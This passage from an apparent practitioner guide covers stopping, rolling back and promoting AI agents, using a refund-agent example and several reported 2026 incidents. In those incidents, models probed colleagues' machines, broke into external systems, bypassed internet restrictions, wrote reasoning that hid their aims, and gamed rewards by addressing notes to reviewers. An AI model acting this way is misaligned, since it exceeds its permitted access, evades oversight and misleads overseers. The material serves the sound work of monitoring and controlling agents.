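Error counts are the simplest triggers, but how soon they stop the agent depends on the period they cover. Suppose the limit is three double payments and a partly repaired agent makes an average of two a day. A counter that resets every midnight would reach three on only about a third of days, while one that runs for the whole stage would usually get there within two days.

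The shop also needs to count the customers an overcorrected agent leaves unpaid. The harness can find them by checking the gateway's ledger for each case the agent closes as paid. If the ledger has no confirmation from the payment provider, the case counts as an error, even if the customer never complains.

Blocked actions can give a warning before any money leaves. If the gateway blocks a second full refund for the same order, each blocked attempt immediately shows that the agent is still trying to pay twice. A breaker that trips after three such attempts would stop the agent after about the same 22 minutes, but the shop would lose nothing. Stopping the agent is still worthwhile because a cap on each order can miss repeated partial refunds.

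Some faults are sequences of steps that are each acceptable alone. For the refund agent, the dangerous sequence is a timeout, a lookup that also times out, and then another payment. A program can recognise this exact sequence and block that payment the first time it happens.

Engineers can't list beforehand every harmful sequence of actions a coding agent might take, so OpenAI uses other models to look for suspicious sequences. IT Brief reports that one of OpenAI's models found a resource missing, tried to log in to other machines belonging to its user, and then probed machines belonging to other employees. The first step could pass for ordinary troubleshooting, but the whole sequence is much harder to explain that way.

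Reviewing everything with a capable model takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that first uses lightweight detectors to inspect the model's internal activity for every token it produces. The detectors pass possible problems to more capable automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and its available written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

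Triggers shouldn't rely on the agent's written reasoning alone. The refund agent's payments, for example, are easier to check than its reasons for making them. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, some of it from Anthropic, in which models' written reasoning did not always match their actual aims. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told Fortune that the company designs its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

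The last trigger is missing data. If the payment provider stops sending records, the count of double payments stays at zero, just as it would if the repair had worked. The breaker should also trip when the newest record is too old, for example three hours old if records normally arrive within two. Engineers can test the monitoring by adding an invented double payment to its data every day and checking that the count goes up.

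The agent must not be able to alter or disable its monitor, and ensuring this takes continual testing. Outside reviewers found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026, which OpenAI says it has patched, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### False alarms and missed faults

A lower threshold catches more faults but also stops the agent more often for no reason. The shop could, for instance, use timeouts as an early warning, because the original fault did most of its damage when they rose from about 20 a day to 200. If timeouts occur independently and the breaker counts them hour by hour, the choice looks like this:

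| Timeouts in an hour that trip the breaker | False alarms on ordinary days | Share of bad hours detected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | More than one a day | 99% |
| 5 | About one every 25 days | 92% |
| 8 | Almost none | 59% |

A breaker set at eight would probably have stopped this three-day incident early, although eight looks like a poor choice in the table. It would have had about a 93% chance of tripping within the first three hours, by which point the shop would have lost about $1,250. It would do much worse against a fault that lasted only an hour. Real timeouts tend to come in bursts, so false alarms would be more common than in the table.

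The right threshold depends on the costs of a false alarm and a missed fault. Suppose a false alarm stops the agent for an hour and costs the shop $200 in staff overtime, while an hour of double payments on a bad day costs about $417. If staff would find the fault within an hour anyway, stopping the agent is worthwhile only when the alarm has at least a 48% chance of being right ($200 ÷ $417). If the fault would otherwise continue for three days and cost $30,000, a 0.7% chance is enough. Operators whose other checks are slow should therefore accept many more false alarms.

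The breaker can also restrict the agent without stopping it completely. When timeouts become common, it could withdraw only the agent's permission to retry payments, and staff would handle those cases instead. Most customers would still get their refunds on time. But the shop would not learn whether the agent now handles timeouts correctly, so it would have to test that separately.

### Who may override an alarm

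OpenAI says that when it restored access to its long-running model in July, it let users resume a session paused by the monitor if they judge the alarm to be false. This is quick, and the user often knows best what the task requires. But users also want their task finished, which gives them a reason to dismiss a real warning.

OpenAI adopted a stricter rule for more serious alarms in August. If its monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it sends a highest-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI aims to send this alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting the activity. The teams then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. An agent could therefore work for about an hour before the pause even when everyone follows the rule. That hour would cost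 about $417 for the refund agent on a bad day.

The rule's main strength is that uncertainty leads to a pause. Without a deadline, a team that can't agree on what an alert means might keep investigating while the agent runs. But people still have to carry out the pause, so the rule isn't strictly a circuit breaker.

OpenAI applies the monitoring to all reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and to all evaluations in which models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools. After deciding on 7 August that its newer Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, it extended the monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools. Its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run that used tools.

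An alarm is also useless if the right people never hear of it. An internal OpenAI team noticed some of the warning signs in late May, before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI reports that the significance of those signs wasn't apparent to the leaders who responded to an incident on 5 July. Anyone who overrides an alarm should therefore record the reason where the next responder will read it.

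At the shop, anyone on the refund team should be able to stop the agent without asking permission, but only a few people should be able to restart it. The manager responsible for the backlog of unpaid refunds shouldn't be one of them, because they have the most to gain from ignoring the alarm. An override should apply to only one alarm and expire after a set time, such as an hour. Otherwise, overriding one harmless alarm can disable the breaker for the rest of the week.

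### How long OpenAI took to stop a run

The DNS incident of 20 September 2026, after which OpenAI paused work on its most capable models, shows that a stop can fail even when detection works. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the alert came within 15 minutes and human review began three minutes later.

OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that this led to confusion about whether staff should stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

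The sequence took up to 2 hours and 48 minutes, of which detection took at most 15 minutes. If the alert had the highest priority, the August rule required a pause within 30 minutes, and staff took about five times as long. Even an immediate alert would have shortened the incident by less than a tenth.

The harm was small, because the agent mostly sent a chatbot clues from a public blog post and never identified the person it was looking for. The same delay at the shop, on a bad day at full volume, would cost about $1,170. The confusion is more worrying than the failure of the automatic stop, because staff apparently doubted that the run should stop because it was still going. Operators can prevent this by writing down which alerts require a stop and who carries it out if the breaker fails. They can also rehearse by setting off a test alert with the automatic stop switched off and timing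 the staff's response.

### The 35-second control

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping jobs on its research computers. Every job receives an identifier and includes it in each request to a model. Before answering, the program running the model checks with Control Room whether a person or a monitor has ordered the job to stop. If so, the program refuses the request, whichever model the job is using.

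OpenAI put the check there because researchers write and often change the code for their own experiments, while all requests for model output pass through only a few programs. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that the stop should therefore work even if an experiment's own code is broken. The shop's gateway has the same advantage over a stop command written into the refund agent.

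Model output ends at most 35 seconds after the order to stop. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that the delay occurs because Control Room briefly stores recent permission checks to cope with the number of requests. OpenAI is working to remove this delay. If Control Room fails, all requests are refused until it works again. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this rule applied first to research on OpenAI's most advanced models, with the rest to follow within days.

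At full volume, the refund agent handles less than one refund in 35 seconds, so stopping it faster would hardly reduce the shop's loss. A faster stop would matter for an agent that makes thousands of calls a minute. Stopping the agent after 35 seconds would also have been too slow to prevent the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order. If the monitor had sent that order automatically in September, the run could have ended within about 16 minutes, but if it had only alerted a person, the same confusion could have followed, and Control Room would have saved little time. OpenAI hasn't published how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms.

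Cutting off the model also doesn't necessarily stop what it has started. CIOL notes that a job's other programs may keep running without new model output. At the shop, for example, the nightly payment program would still pay refunds that the agent had submitted. When operators measure how long a stop takes, they should count until the last payment, and the breaker has to block both the agent and the payment program.

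### Reopening after a trip

A person should close the breaker only after engineers have found out why it tripped. The agent then needs to pass more than one probe, including under the conditions that caused the failure.

If the harness withholds the payment confirmation in one test, a repair that has failed completely will show up immediately, but a partial failure takes more tests to find. If the repaired agent still pays twice after one timeout in ten, it would pass a single test 90% of the time, and staff would need 29 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once (1 − 0.9²⁹). In normal operation, the agent would need to process about 2,900 refunds to encounter 29 timeouts. Staff should check each test payment against the provider's records before counting it as a success.

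Work that builds up while the breaker is open can cause a new failure. OpenAI describes such a case on its status page. A breaker had paused some of the operations that assign computers to its models, but other automated systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the breaker was released, all the changes ran at once and took several models' computers out of service. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes.

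If the refund agent's breaker stays open for six hours, about 500 requests accumulate, and staff will probably pay the most urgent ones by hand. The harness should therefore discard any payments the agent had planned before the stop and make the agent reread each order. A token bucket can spread the remaining refunds over several hours, so the breaker has time to trip again before the agent has paid them all.

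## Automatic rollback of permissions and actions

A circuit breaker can stop the refund agent after three double payments, but it doesn't recover the $150. Rollback means returning to an earlier state. After a repeat failure, operators may want to roll back the agent's permissions, its version, or the changes it made to money and data.

| What goes back | Example at the shop | What this requires |
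|---|---|---|
| Permission set | The agent can draft refunds but no longer pay them | A gateway that checks current permissions before each call |
| Agent version | Last week's model, instructions and memory replace today's | A saved version that works under today's conditions |
| Effects of actions | A customer returns the second $50 | A complete record, and often someone else's cooperation |

*Revisable by Design* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents in general. Operators can always roll back an agent's context by deleting the later part, but they can undo only some of its changes to the outside world.

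### Permissions

The shop can withdraw a permission immediately because it controls the gateway. When the breaker trips, the gateway changes one entry and rejects the next payment. Because nobody outside the shop has to agree and a false alarm wastes only some of the agent's working time, a program can withdraw the permission without waiting for a person.

The program shouldn't restore all the permissions from an earlier date, because the earlier set may have been wider. If the shop withdrew permission on Wednesday for the agent to retry payments, going back to Monday's settings would give the agent that permission again. The harness can avoid this by keeping only the permissions that appear in both the current set and the earlier one. A rollback then never adds a permission, which fits Eide and Holt's rule that only people may extend an agent's authority.

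### Agent versions

Going back to an earlier version helps only if that version works. Right after the incident, the shop has only the version that paid twice. Once a repaired version has passed a stage or two, the shop can return to it if a later change fails, provided it still works with the current payment service, order records and settings.

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, made its losses worse on 1 August 2012 by returning to an earlier version of its software. The *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes the case. Knight had written new code for its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician forgot to install the code on one of the router's eight servers, which still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had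 originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 engineers moved the part that counted the shares and did not retest the rest.

The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on the old function. When orders with this flag reached the eighth server on 1 August, that server kept sending orders to the market without registering that the customers' orders were already complete.

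Knight's staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. The old function was still on those servers too, and the flagged orders now activated it there. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in more than 397 million shares. Knight lost over $460 million. The SEC doesn't say how much of the loss resulted from the rollback.

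The earlier version was harmless until orders began to carry the flag. The shop could make the same mistake if its payment provider introduced a "pending" response and engineers changed the agent to wait when it received one. An earlier version might treat "pending" as a failure and pay again. Before each stage, engineers should therefore test the version they would return to against the current payment service.

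Knight would have done better to disconnect the router before changing its code. The SEC found that Knight's technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but no program enforced it. Operators should withdraw an agent's permissions before they change its version, so that choosing the wrong version can't do any harm.

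A version rollback is much safer when the system hasn't yet affected anything outside itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one from February 2026, when the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Mythos Preview. The model had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before it had learned these habits, and changed the training tasks so that the model wouldn't learn them again.

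This rollback set training back three days, and nobody outside the company had to return anything. It removed two habits Anthropic had noticed, but the checkpoint may have had others. Anthropic later found more flawed training tasks, and it suspects that such flaws contributed to the break-ins it disclosed in July, which happened during evaluations.

Rolling back an agent's model may also leave the fault in its memory. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, warns that stopping a harmful event doesn't necessarily repair its cause. Suppose the refund agent noted during the incident that timed-out refunds need a second payment, and later copied the note into a summary and used the summary to write a skill. If engineers delete only the note, the agent can still follow the skill. Restoring the whole memory from before the incident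 removes all three, and anything useful the agent has learned since. Chen and colleagues found little research on repairing such copies or on what happens when agents start learning again.

### Snapshots

The effects of an agent's actions are the hardest to roll back. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring something exactly: there must be a full record of its earlier state, whoever restores it must be able to do so without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An edit to a private file can meet all three conditions. A refund meets at most the first, because the money is now in the customer's account.

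Waghmare and Sufi also labelled 536 tools that agents can use. They put 115 of the 203 tools they didn't class as harmless reads, or 57%, in the least reversible class. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample with the help of AI, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the drafts, and in most of the other cases Sufi put the tool in a less reversible class.

A snapshot records data at one moment, but restoring it can destroy work people have done since. In one experiment, an agent edited a text file and another writer then changed it. Restoring the whole file removed both sets of changes. A merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved the other writer's work if the two had changed separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved. In a database test, removing a table the agent had created also erased a row someone had added later. The database then matched its state before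 the agent acted, so a simple comparison would have made the rollback look successful.

At the shop, restoring a snapshot could cause far more double payments than it corrects. Suppose the agent damages some order records, and at 3 p.m. engineers restore the copy from midnight. By then the shop has paid about 1,250 refunds that the copy doesn't show. If the agent reprocesses the day's requests and relies on the order records, it will pay all those refunds again, costing the shop about $62,500. The gateway's separate ledger would prevent this, unless someone restores the ledger from midnight too.

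### Compensating actions

When operators can't restore the earlier state, they may be able to offset the effect of an agent's action with a new action, called a compensating action. Cancelling a flight compensates for booking it, and reclaiming $50 compensates for refunding it twice. This doesn't fully restore the original state, since the airline may keep a fee and the customer gets a demand for money.

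In 1987, database researchers proposed undoing the completed steps of a long job, which they called a saga, when a later step fails. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) adapts this approach to agents. Its example is an agent that books a flight and a hotel but then can't get a car. A program outside the model logs every tool call, with its inputs and results. When a call fails, the program may retry it or look for an alternative. If neither works, it uses the log to cancel the bookings, starting with those that depend on others. The confirmation numbers are in the log, so the model doesn't have to remember them. On complex problems, Perera and colleagues found this at least 1.5 times as fast as a system in which a language model plans the recovery.

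Two of the program's rules would be dangerous for refunds. Like Agyemang and colleagues' system, it retries errors that look temporary, which may include timeouts. Also, if it can't find a compensating action for a tool, it assumes the tool has no side effects. If it found no way to reclaim a refund, it would therefore leave the double payment in place and carry on. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is a simplification. The shop should instead assume that an action without a known compensation is irreversible.

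Operators can find these gaps earlier by working out how to undo an action before they allow it. The system in *POLAR* (2026) derives the recovery steps before a tool call, so a person can inspect them before approving the call. For a refund, one step would be asking the customer to return the money, which shows that the shop can't complete the recovery alone.

Compensation can also fail or do new harm. To recover the $30,000 from the original incident, the shop would have to collect $50 for each of 600 double payments. If customers return only 80% of them, the shop still loses $6,000. If the shop's list of double payments is wrong, the shop takes money from people who received only one refund. *Always-On Agents* (2026) recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it, which would make such a list easier to check. A reclaim can also time out, and a program that retries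 it may charge the customer twice. The shop should therefore put the same limits on reclaims as on refunds and have a person check the list first.

### Idempotency keys

It is much better to prevent a double payment than to reclaim it. An idempotency key is an identifier that makes a repeated request count only once. For the refund agent, it works like this:

1. The harness sends a $50 payment with a key based on the approved request, such as "refund-48213".
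2. The payment provider pays the customer and stores the key with the result, but its confirmation gets lost.
3. After the timeout, the harness sends the same request with the same key.
4. The provider recognises the key and returns the stored confirmation without paying again.

If the first request never arrived, the provider has no record of the key and issues the refund. Either way, the customer gets exactly one refund. The gateway's reservations also prevent double payments, but they leave some customers unpaid until someone checks.

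The key doesn't work if the agent generates it. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that made a transfer through a simulated bank and was then restored to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent no longer had its first key, so it generated a new one, and the bank accepted the repeated transfer as new. This happened in all 10 trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the 10 without one. The harness should therefore create the key from the number of the approved request, which stays the same however often the agent restarts.

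Keys can also expire. If the provider keeps them for 24 hours and the agent returns after a three-day suspension, the provider will treat a repeated payment as new. If a customer asks for the same refund by chat and by e-mail, the two requests have different keys, so the shop still needs its cap on each order.

### Reconciling unfinished work

Stopping an agent usually leaves some of its work unfinished, and someone has to find out what happened before the agent continues. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* gives the example of a hospital agent that orders supplies just before its connection fails. The supplier accepts the order, but the agent's saved state is still "awaiting confirmation". The hospital may get two shipments if the agent tries again when the connection returns, and urgent supplies may be late if it waits, so someone has to check the order against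 the supplier's records.

After a Microsoft 365 outage on 12 and 13 November 2026, unrelated to AI agents, the city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online counters closed over the weekend, even though Microsoft had begun to restore its services. The council then reopened the counters one by one after checks.

At the shop, staff should list every refund the agent started but didn't close, look up each one in the payment provider's records and update the gateway's ledger. Refunds the provider never started go back to the queue, and a person handles unclear cases. Staff also have to add the refunds they paid by hand during the suspension, because the agent's saved state doesn't include them.

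Changing the order in which an agent makes and records payments doesn't remove the need for reconciliation. If the agent pays first and crashes before recording the payment, it may pay again. If it records the payment first and crashes before paying, the customer gets nothing. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, interrupted 96 test workflows between these steps. After the restart, the agent repeated or skipped an action in 90 cases when the record came second and in 93 when it came first. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares recovery systems built for agents and concludes that none removes the need to reconcile effects that have already reached outside services.

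### Approvals that return with an old state

Restoring an agent's saved state also restores the approvals it held when that state was saved. Suppose a manager approves a $180 refund on Monday and withdraws the approval on Tuesday because the claim looks fraudulent. On Wednesday, engineers restore the agent's state from Monday. The agent has the approval again, and its restored memory contains no record that the manager withdrew it.

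A rollback can also restore an approval that the agent has already used. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a service that checked only whether an approval was genuine accepted it a second time, while a service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected it.

Wu and colleagues studied such problems more broadly in five systems that save and restore agents, using 1,735 test runs. They mainly found that a restore can work as designed and still put the agent in a situation that never existed, because some records revert to an earlier version and others don't. For example, an agent's files may return to the version before a repair while its notes still show that the repaired version passed its tests. The agent could then release the faulty files without testing them again.

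Wu and colleagues found failures in all five systems, and each of the two most common kinds appeared in about two-thirds of runs. Probably far fewer of the failures would cause real harm, because the study counted any mismatch that could change a task's outcome. The refund agent's main risk is an outside action that the restored state doesn't record. This failure appeared in only 2.3% of runs, but few test tasks involved actions on outside services, so the rate could be much higher for an agent that makes payments all day.

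The shop should keep its approvals, payment ledger and idempotency keys outside the state that engineers restore. The gateway can then look up the current approval before each payment. When it isn't clear which approvals still hold, the shop can cancel them all and have staff approve the open cases again.

### Letting the failed agent repair the harm

Operators could also have the agent repair the damage it causes. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that does this with a written rule for each kind of incident. Each rule names the tool that triggers a check, describes in plain language what counts as an incident, and lists the steps to contain and repair it. In one example, a household robot pours coffee onto a television that is switched on, and the rule has it turn off the television and clean up the spill. The agent then ends its task and writes a new rule to block similar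 plans in future.

Xiao and colleagues tested the system on coding agents, simulated household robots and agents that operate a web browser. They report success rates above 90% for detecting incidents, repairing them and preventing them from recurring. The system raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, although the browser agent completed only eight of its 35.

The repair rate covers only harm that the agents could repair. Xiao and colleagues reported no repair results for 18 of the coding agents' 25 kinds of incident because they considered the effects irreversible. These incidents included deleting sensitive files and posting them online. The system can at best prevent such incidents from happening again.

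A more serious weakness is that the agent that caused the incident also decides whether one has occurred and carries out the repair. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends on the agent's reasoning and may become less reliable on complex tasks. When they removed the written repair steps and the agents had to work out their own, the success rate fell from 92% to 81% for the robots and from 98% to 77% for the browser agents. Much of the system's success therefore comes from people planning the repair beforehand.

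If the refund agent still mishandles timeouts, it will probably do so during the repair too. It might reclaim $50, get no response and reclaim it again. It would also need permission to move money just after the breaker had withdrawn that permission. The shop can avoid both problems by having a separate program with its own account make the reclaims. That program should be able to collect only from a list that staff have approved, and it should send an idempotency key with every reclaim.

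## How much evidence justifies the next step

After the refund agent has handled 5% of the work for a while without trouble, the shop has to decide whether to give it more. A promotion criterion is the evidence the agent must produce before it moves to the next stage. It specifies what counts as an error, how many cases staff will check, how many errors they will accept, and the conditions under which the agent must have worked.

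Operators should set the criterion for the next step before the stage begins, as they should with a canary's size and metrics. Otherwise, a manager with a backlog of refunds who sees one double payment in 2,500 can easily decide that one is acceptable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of research and practice, recommends writing down, before seeing any results, the smallest difference that would change the decision.

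Each criterion should cover one kind of action. In Jarmak's example, hundreds of clean restarts of a service are no evidence that an agent can safely replace passwords. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, also grants autonomy separately for each class of task. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) says that each higher level of autonomy should require more test scenarios and a higher pass mark, but leaves engineers to set the numbers.

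### The rule of three

Suppose the agent makes an error on a fraction *p* of refunds, independently each time. The chance that *n* refunds in a row are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, operators rule out any error rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out therefore satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so

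*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies the exact formula to the refund agent at full volume, when it pays 2,000 refunds a day at an average of $50 each.

| Clean refunds in a row | Highest error rate still possible | Loss per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | $25,900 |
| 100 | 3.0% | $2,950 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | $299 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $100 |

The first row matters because some systems stop asking for approval after ten clean cases. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) call this rule common and calculate that an operator's own stated risk tolerance would require 3 to 15 times as much evidence. They work for a company with its own system for approving agents' actions, but the 25.9% follows directly from the formula.

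If the shop wants to limit its expected loss at full volume to $100 a day, it can accept an error rate of at most 0.1%, so it needs 3,000 refunds without an error. At the 5% stage, that takes 30 days. The real error rate is probably well below 0.1%, but 30 days without an error isn't enough evidence to show that.

A test that allows no errors will also reject many good agents. An agent with an error rate of 0.05%, half the permitted maximum, has only a 22% chance of handling 3,000 refunds without an error. The shop could instead allow up to three errors in 7,750 refunds, though the stage would then last 78 days. An agent at the 0.1% limit would still have only a 5% chance of passing, while the better agent's chance would rise to about 46%.

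Choosing between such tests in advance is part of power analysis, which relates the number of cases to the chance of detecting a difference that matters. Jarmak advises estimating the normal variation from a small pilot, using that to calculate the number of cases, and adding a margin in case the pilot was unrepresentative. Calculating power afterwards from the observed result is circular, because a small observed difference will always make the power look low.

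For rare and severe errors, collecting the required number of clean actions can be impractical. To rule out a one-in-100,000 chance of destroying valuable records, an agent would need about 300,000 clean deletions, which would take more than eight years at 100 a day. Jarmak concludes that even a spotless record can't justify more autonomy for an action like this, and that a person should always have to approve it. Taneja and Weber's system likewise always requires approval for 13 of its 33 classes of action.

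### Clean cases that don't test the repair

The 3,000 refunds can all go through without a double payment even if the repair is partly broken. If 1% of them timed out, the repair was tested only about 30 times, and the agent could still pay twice after up to about 10% of timeouts.

If one timeout in ten led to a double payment, an ordinary day at full volume, with 20 timeouts, would bring two double payments and a loss of $100, which is within the criterion. A day like those of the incident, with 200 timeouts, would bring 20 double payments and a loss of $1,000. The bound on the overall error rate holds only while timeouts remain as rare as they were during the test.

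*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies statistical guarantees for agents' multi-step tasks, similarly warns that these guarantees depend on assumptions the audits don't test, including the assumption that results from one setting carry over to another. Changing an assumption can change the guaranteed figure substantially.

The shop therefore needs a separate criterion for timeouts. To keep the loss on a bad day to $100, the agent can pay twice after at most 1% of timeouts. Ruling out a higher rate takes 300 timeouts without a double payment. At the 5% stage, about one timeout a day occurs naturally, so reaching 300 would take about 300 days. If the harness withholds ten confirmations a day to cause timeouts, it takes about a month. Simulating timeouts in shadow mode is much faster still, but it doesn't test the real payment service.

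The rule of three also assumes the cases are independent. If customers typically submit three nearly identical requests at a time, 3,000 clean refunds may amount to only about 1,000 independent tests. The limit on the error rate then rises from 0.1% to 0.3%.

### Checking until the result looks good

An agent with an error rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-refund test by luck. If it fails and the shop retests it without changing it, it gets another 5% chance. Over five tests, its chance of passing at least once is 23%.

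If staff instead watch a running count and promote the agent after any 3,000 clean refunds in a row, its chance of promotion within the same 15,000 refunds rises to about 53%. The increase comes from many more opportunities to pass by luck, not from any improvement in the agent. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a proposal for giving agents autonomy skill by skill, requires separate batches of outputs for promotion and allows overlapping ones only for monitoring. Separate batches reduce the problem but don't remove it, since the agent still has a 23% chance of promotion.

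One good result can be misleading. Jarmak describes an evaluation in which one of two agent configurations initially led by 0.054 points, mostly because of a single task. After three runs of each, the lead had shrunk to 0.0035, too small to distinguish from chance, and the difference on that task had disappeared.

Sequential testing lets staff check as often as they like without raising the chance of a false pass. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the basic method during the Second World War. The shop first chooses two error rates, for example 0.02% for a good agent and 0.1% for an unacceptable one. It then keeps a running ratio that starts at 1:

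1. After each clean refund, it multiplies the ratio by 0.9998 ÷ 0.999, or about 1.0008, because a good agent is slightly more likely to produce one.
2. After each error, it divides the ratio by 5, because the unacceptable agent is five times as likely to produce one.
3. It promotes the agent if the ratio reaches 20 and sends it back for repair if the ratio falls to 1/20.

For an agent with an error rate of 0.1%, the average value of the ratio stays at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. That limit therefore holds even if staff check the ratio after each refund. An agent that makes no errors needs about 3,740 refunds to reach 20, a quarter more than in the fixed test, and each error adds about 2,010 refunds to that total. Two errors within the first 250 refunds end the trial.

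As in a canary, the agent has to stay the same throughout, so the ratio starts again at 1 after any repair.

### What belongs in the record

Some errors appear only after the stage has ended. Jarmak therefore attaches each later outcome to the original decision, so that these failures don't stay recorded as successes. If staff need three days to check refunds against the payment provider's records, refunds from the last three days of the stage don't count as evidence yet.

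When people approve each action, the approval rate can overstate the agent's ability. In Jarmak's example, a reviewer approves every database query but first corrects its time range or customer. The approval rate is 100%, yet the agent would keep making these errors if it worked alone. Jarmak recommends recording what the reviewer changed and including proposals that the reviewer rejected or that timed out. If unchanged approvals become more common while rollbacks also increase, the reviewers are probably reading less carefully.

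A practitioner article that Jarmak cites suggests extending an agent's authority once people approve about 95% of its proposals unchanged. The article offers no measurements to support this figure, and the percentage means little without the number of cases. If people approve 19 of 20 proposals unchanged, up to about 22% of proposals could still need correction, compared with up to about 6% if they approve 950 of 1,000.

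According to Jarmak, a new model, prompt or harness also reopens the question of whether the agent is ready for the next step. But if the shop restarts a 30-day count after every change, the stage will never finish when the supplier replaces the model every three weeks and the shop can't keep the old version. *Soei* describes a quicker approach, in which engineers rerun recorded tests after a change and the agent automatically loses autonomy if a measure gets worse than its threshold. This works only for faults that the tests cover, so the shop should probably restart the count for the permission that caused the incident and use recorded tests for safer permissions, such as drafting a refund.

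Jarmak's advice on promotion is sensible but has little direct evidence behind it. Jarmak says it rests on that practitioner article and one controlled study of how well reviewers understood an agent's behaviour.

### Trust scores

Some systems reduce an agent's record to one number. *SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a trust score to decide which information an agent may see and act on. The score estimates the probability that the agent will handle sensitive information responsibly. A separate, more trusted model may raise the agent's level when the score exceeds a threshold (0.98 in the paper's example).

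The system starts from a uniform prior, meaning that it initially treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. In the calculation, this has the same effect as starting with one success and one failure. If every operation has a weight of 1, then

Trust score = (1 + successes) / (2 + successes + violations)

After 48 clean operations, the score is 49/50, or exactly 0.98, and one more clean operation raises it above the threshold. But by the rule of three, an agent with either record could still fail about 6% of the time. If the shop used this score for refunds, the agent could be promoted after half a day at the 5% stage and then lose up to about $6,000 a day at full volume.

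The threshold applies to the average of the plausible success rates, so much of the range can lie below it. After 49 clean operations, there is still a 36% chance, under the score's own assumptions, that the true success rate is under 98%. The agent would need 148 clean operations to bring that chance down to 5%. Lonkar's audit avoids this weakness by requiring the pessimistic end of an estimate to exceed a margin fixed in advance, so a change that looks very good in a small sample remains unproven.

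Li and colleagues base the score on the agent's last 100 operations. One violation among them still leaves a score of 100/102, just above 0.98, so although the system lowers an agent's level as soon as it detects a violation, the agent could soon qualify to regain it. At the refund agent's 5% stage, the original incident would drop out of the window after one day. Even 100 clean operations can't rule out an error rate of 3%, so no threshold on this window could establish the 0.1% rate the shop needs. For larger promotions, they suggest looking back over 150, 200 or more operations, still far below the 3,000 needed to establish that rate.

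These figures assume equal weights. The actual system gives more weight to operations on sensitive information, but the paper doesn't specify the two constants that determine how much. If each operation had a weight of 10, five clean ones would be enough.

### When a good result offsets a bad one

Combining several measures into one score creates a different problem. If the shop did this with speed, customer satisfaction and double payments, fast and friendly service could make up for paying people twice.

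*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) tested two rules for deciding whether a coding agent may write to a file. One rule adds up weighted risk signals and refuses the action if the total reaches a threshold. The other refuses if any mandatory check fails or returns no result. Half of the 174 constructed test cases had a planted fault, and the rest were harmless. The correct response was to block the action in 63 of the faulty cases, such as those with a hidden password, and to ask a person in the other 24, such as those that switched off a software test.

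The weighted score allowed 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked and all 24 that needed a person. Its weights (0.45, 0.30 and 0.25) and threshold (0.6) came from a vendor's published example. No single signal could reach the threshold, so one serious fault was never enough for a refusal. The mandatory checks allowed none of the 63 and, at first, seven of the 24. After Zabolotnii improved the checks, they allowed none of the 24, but this result came from the same cases that had revealed the gaps.

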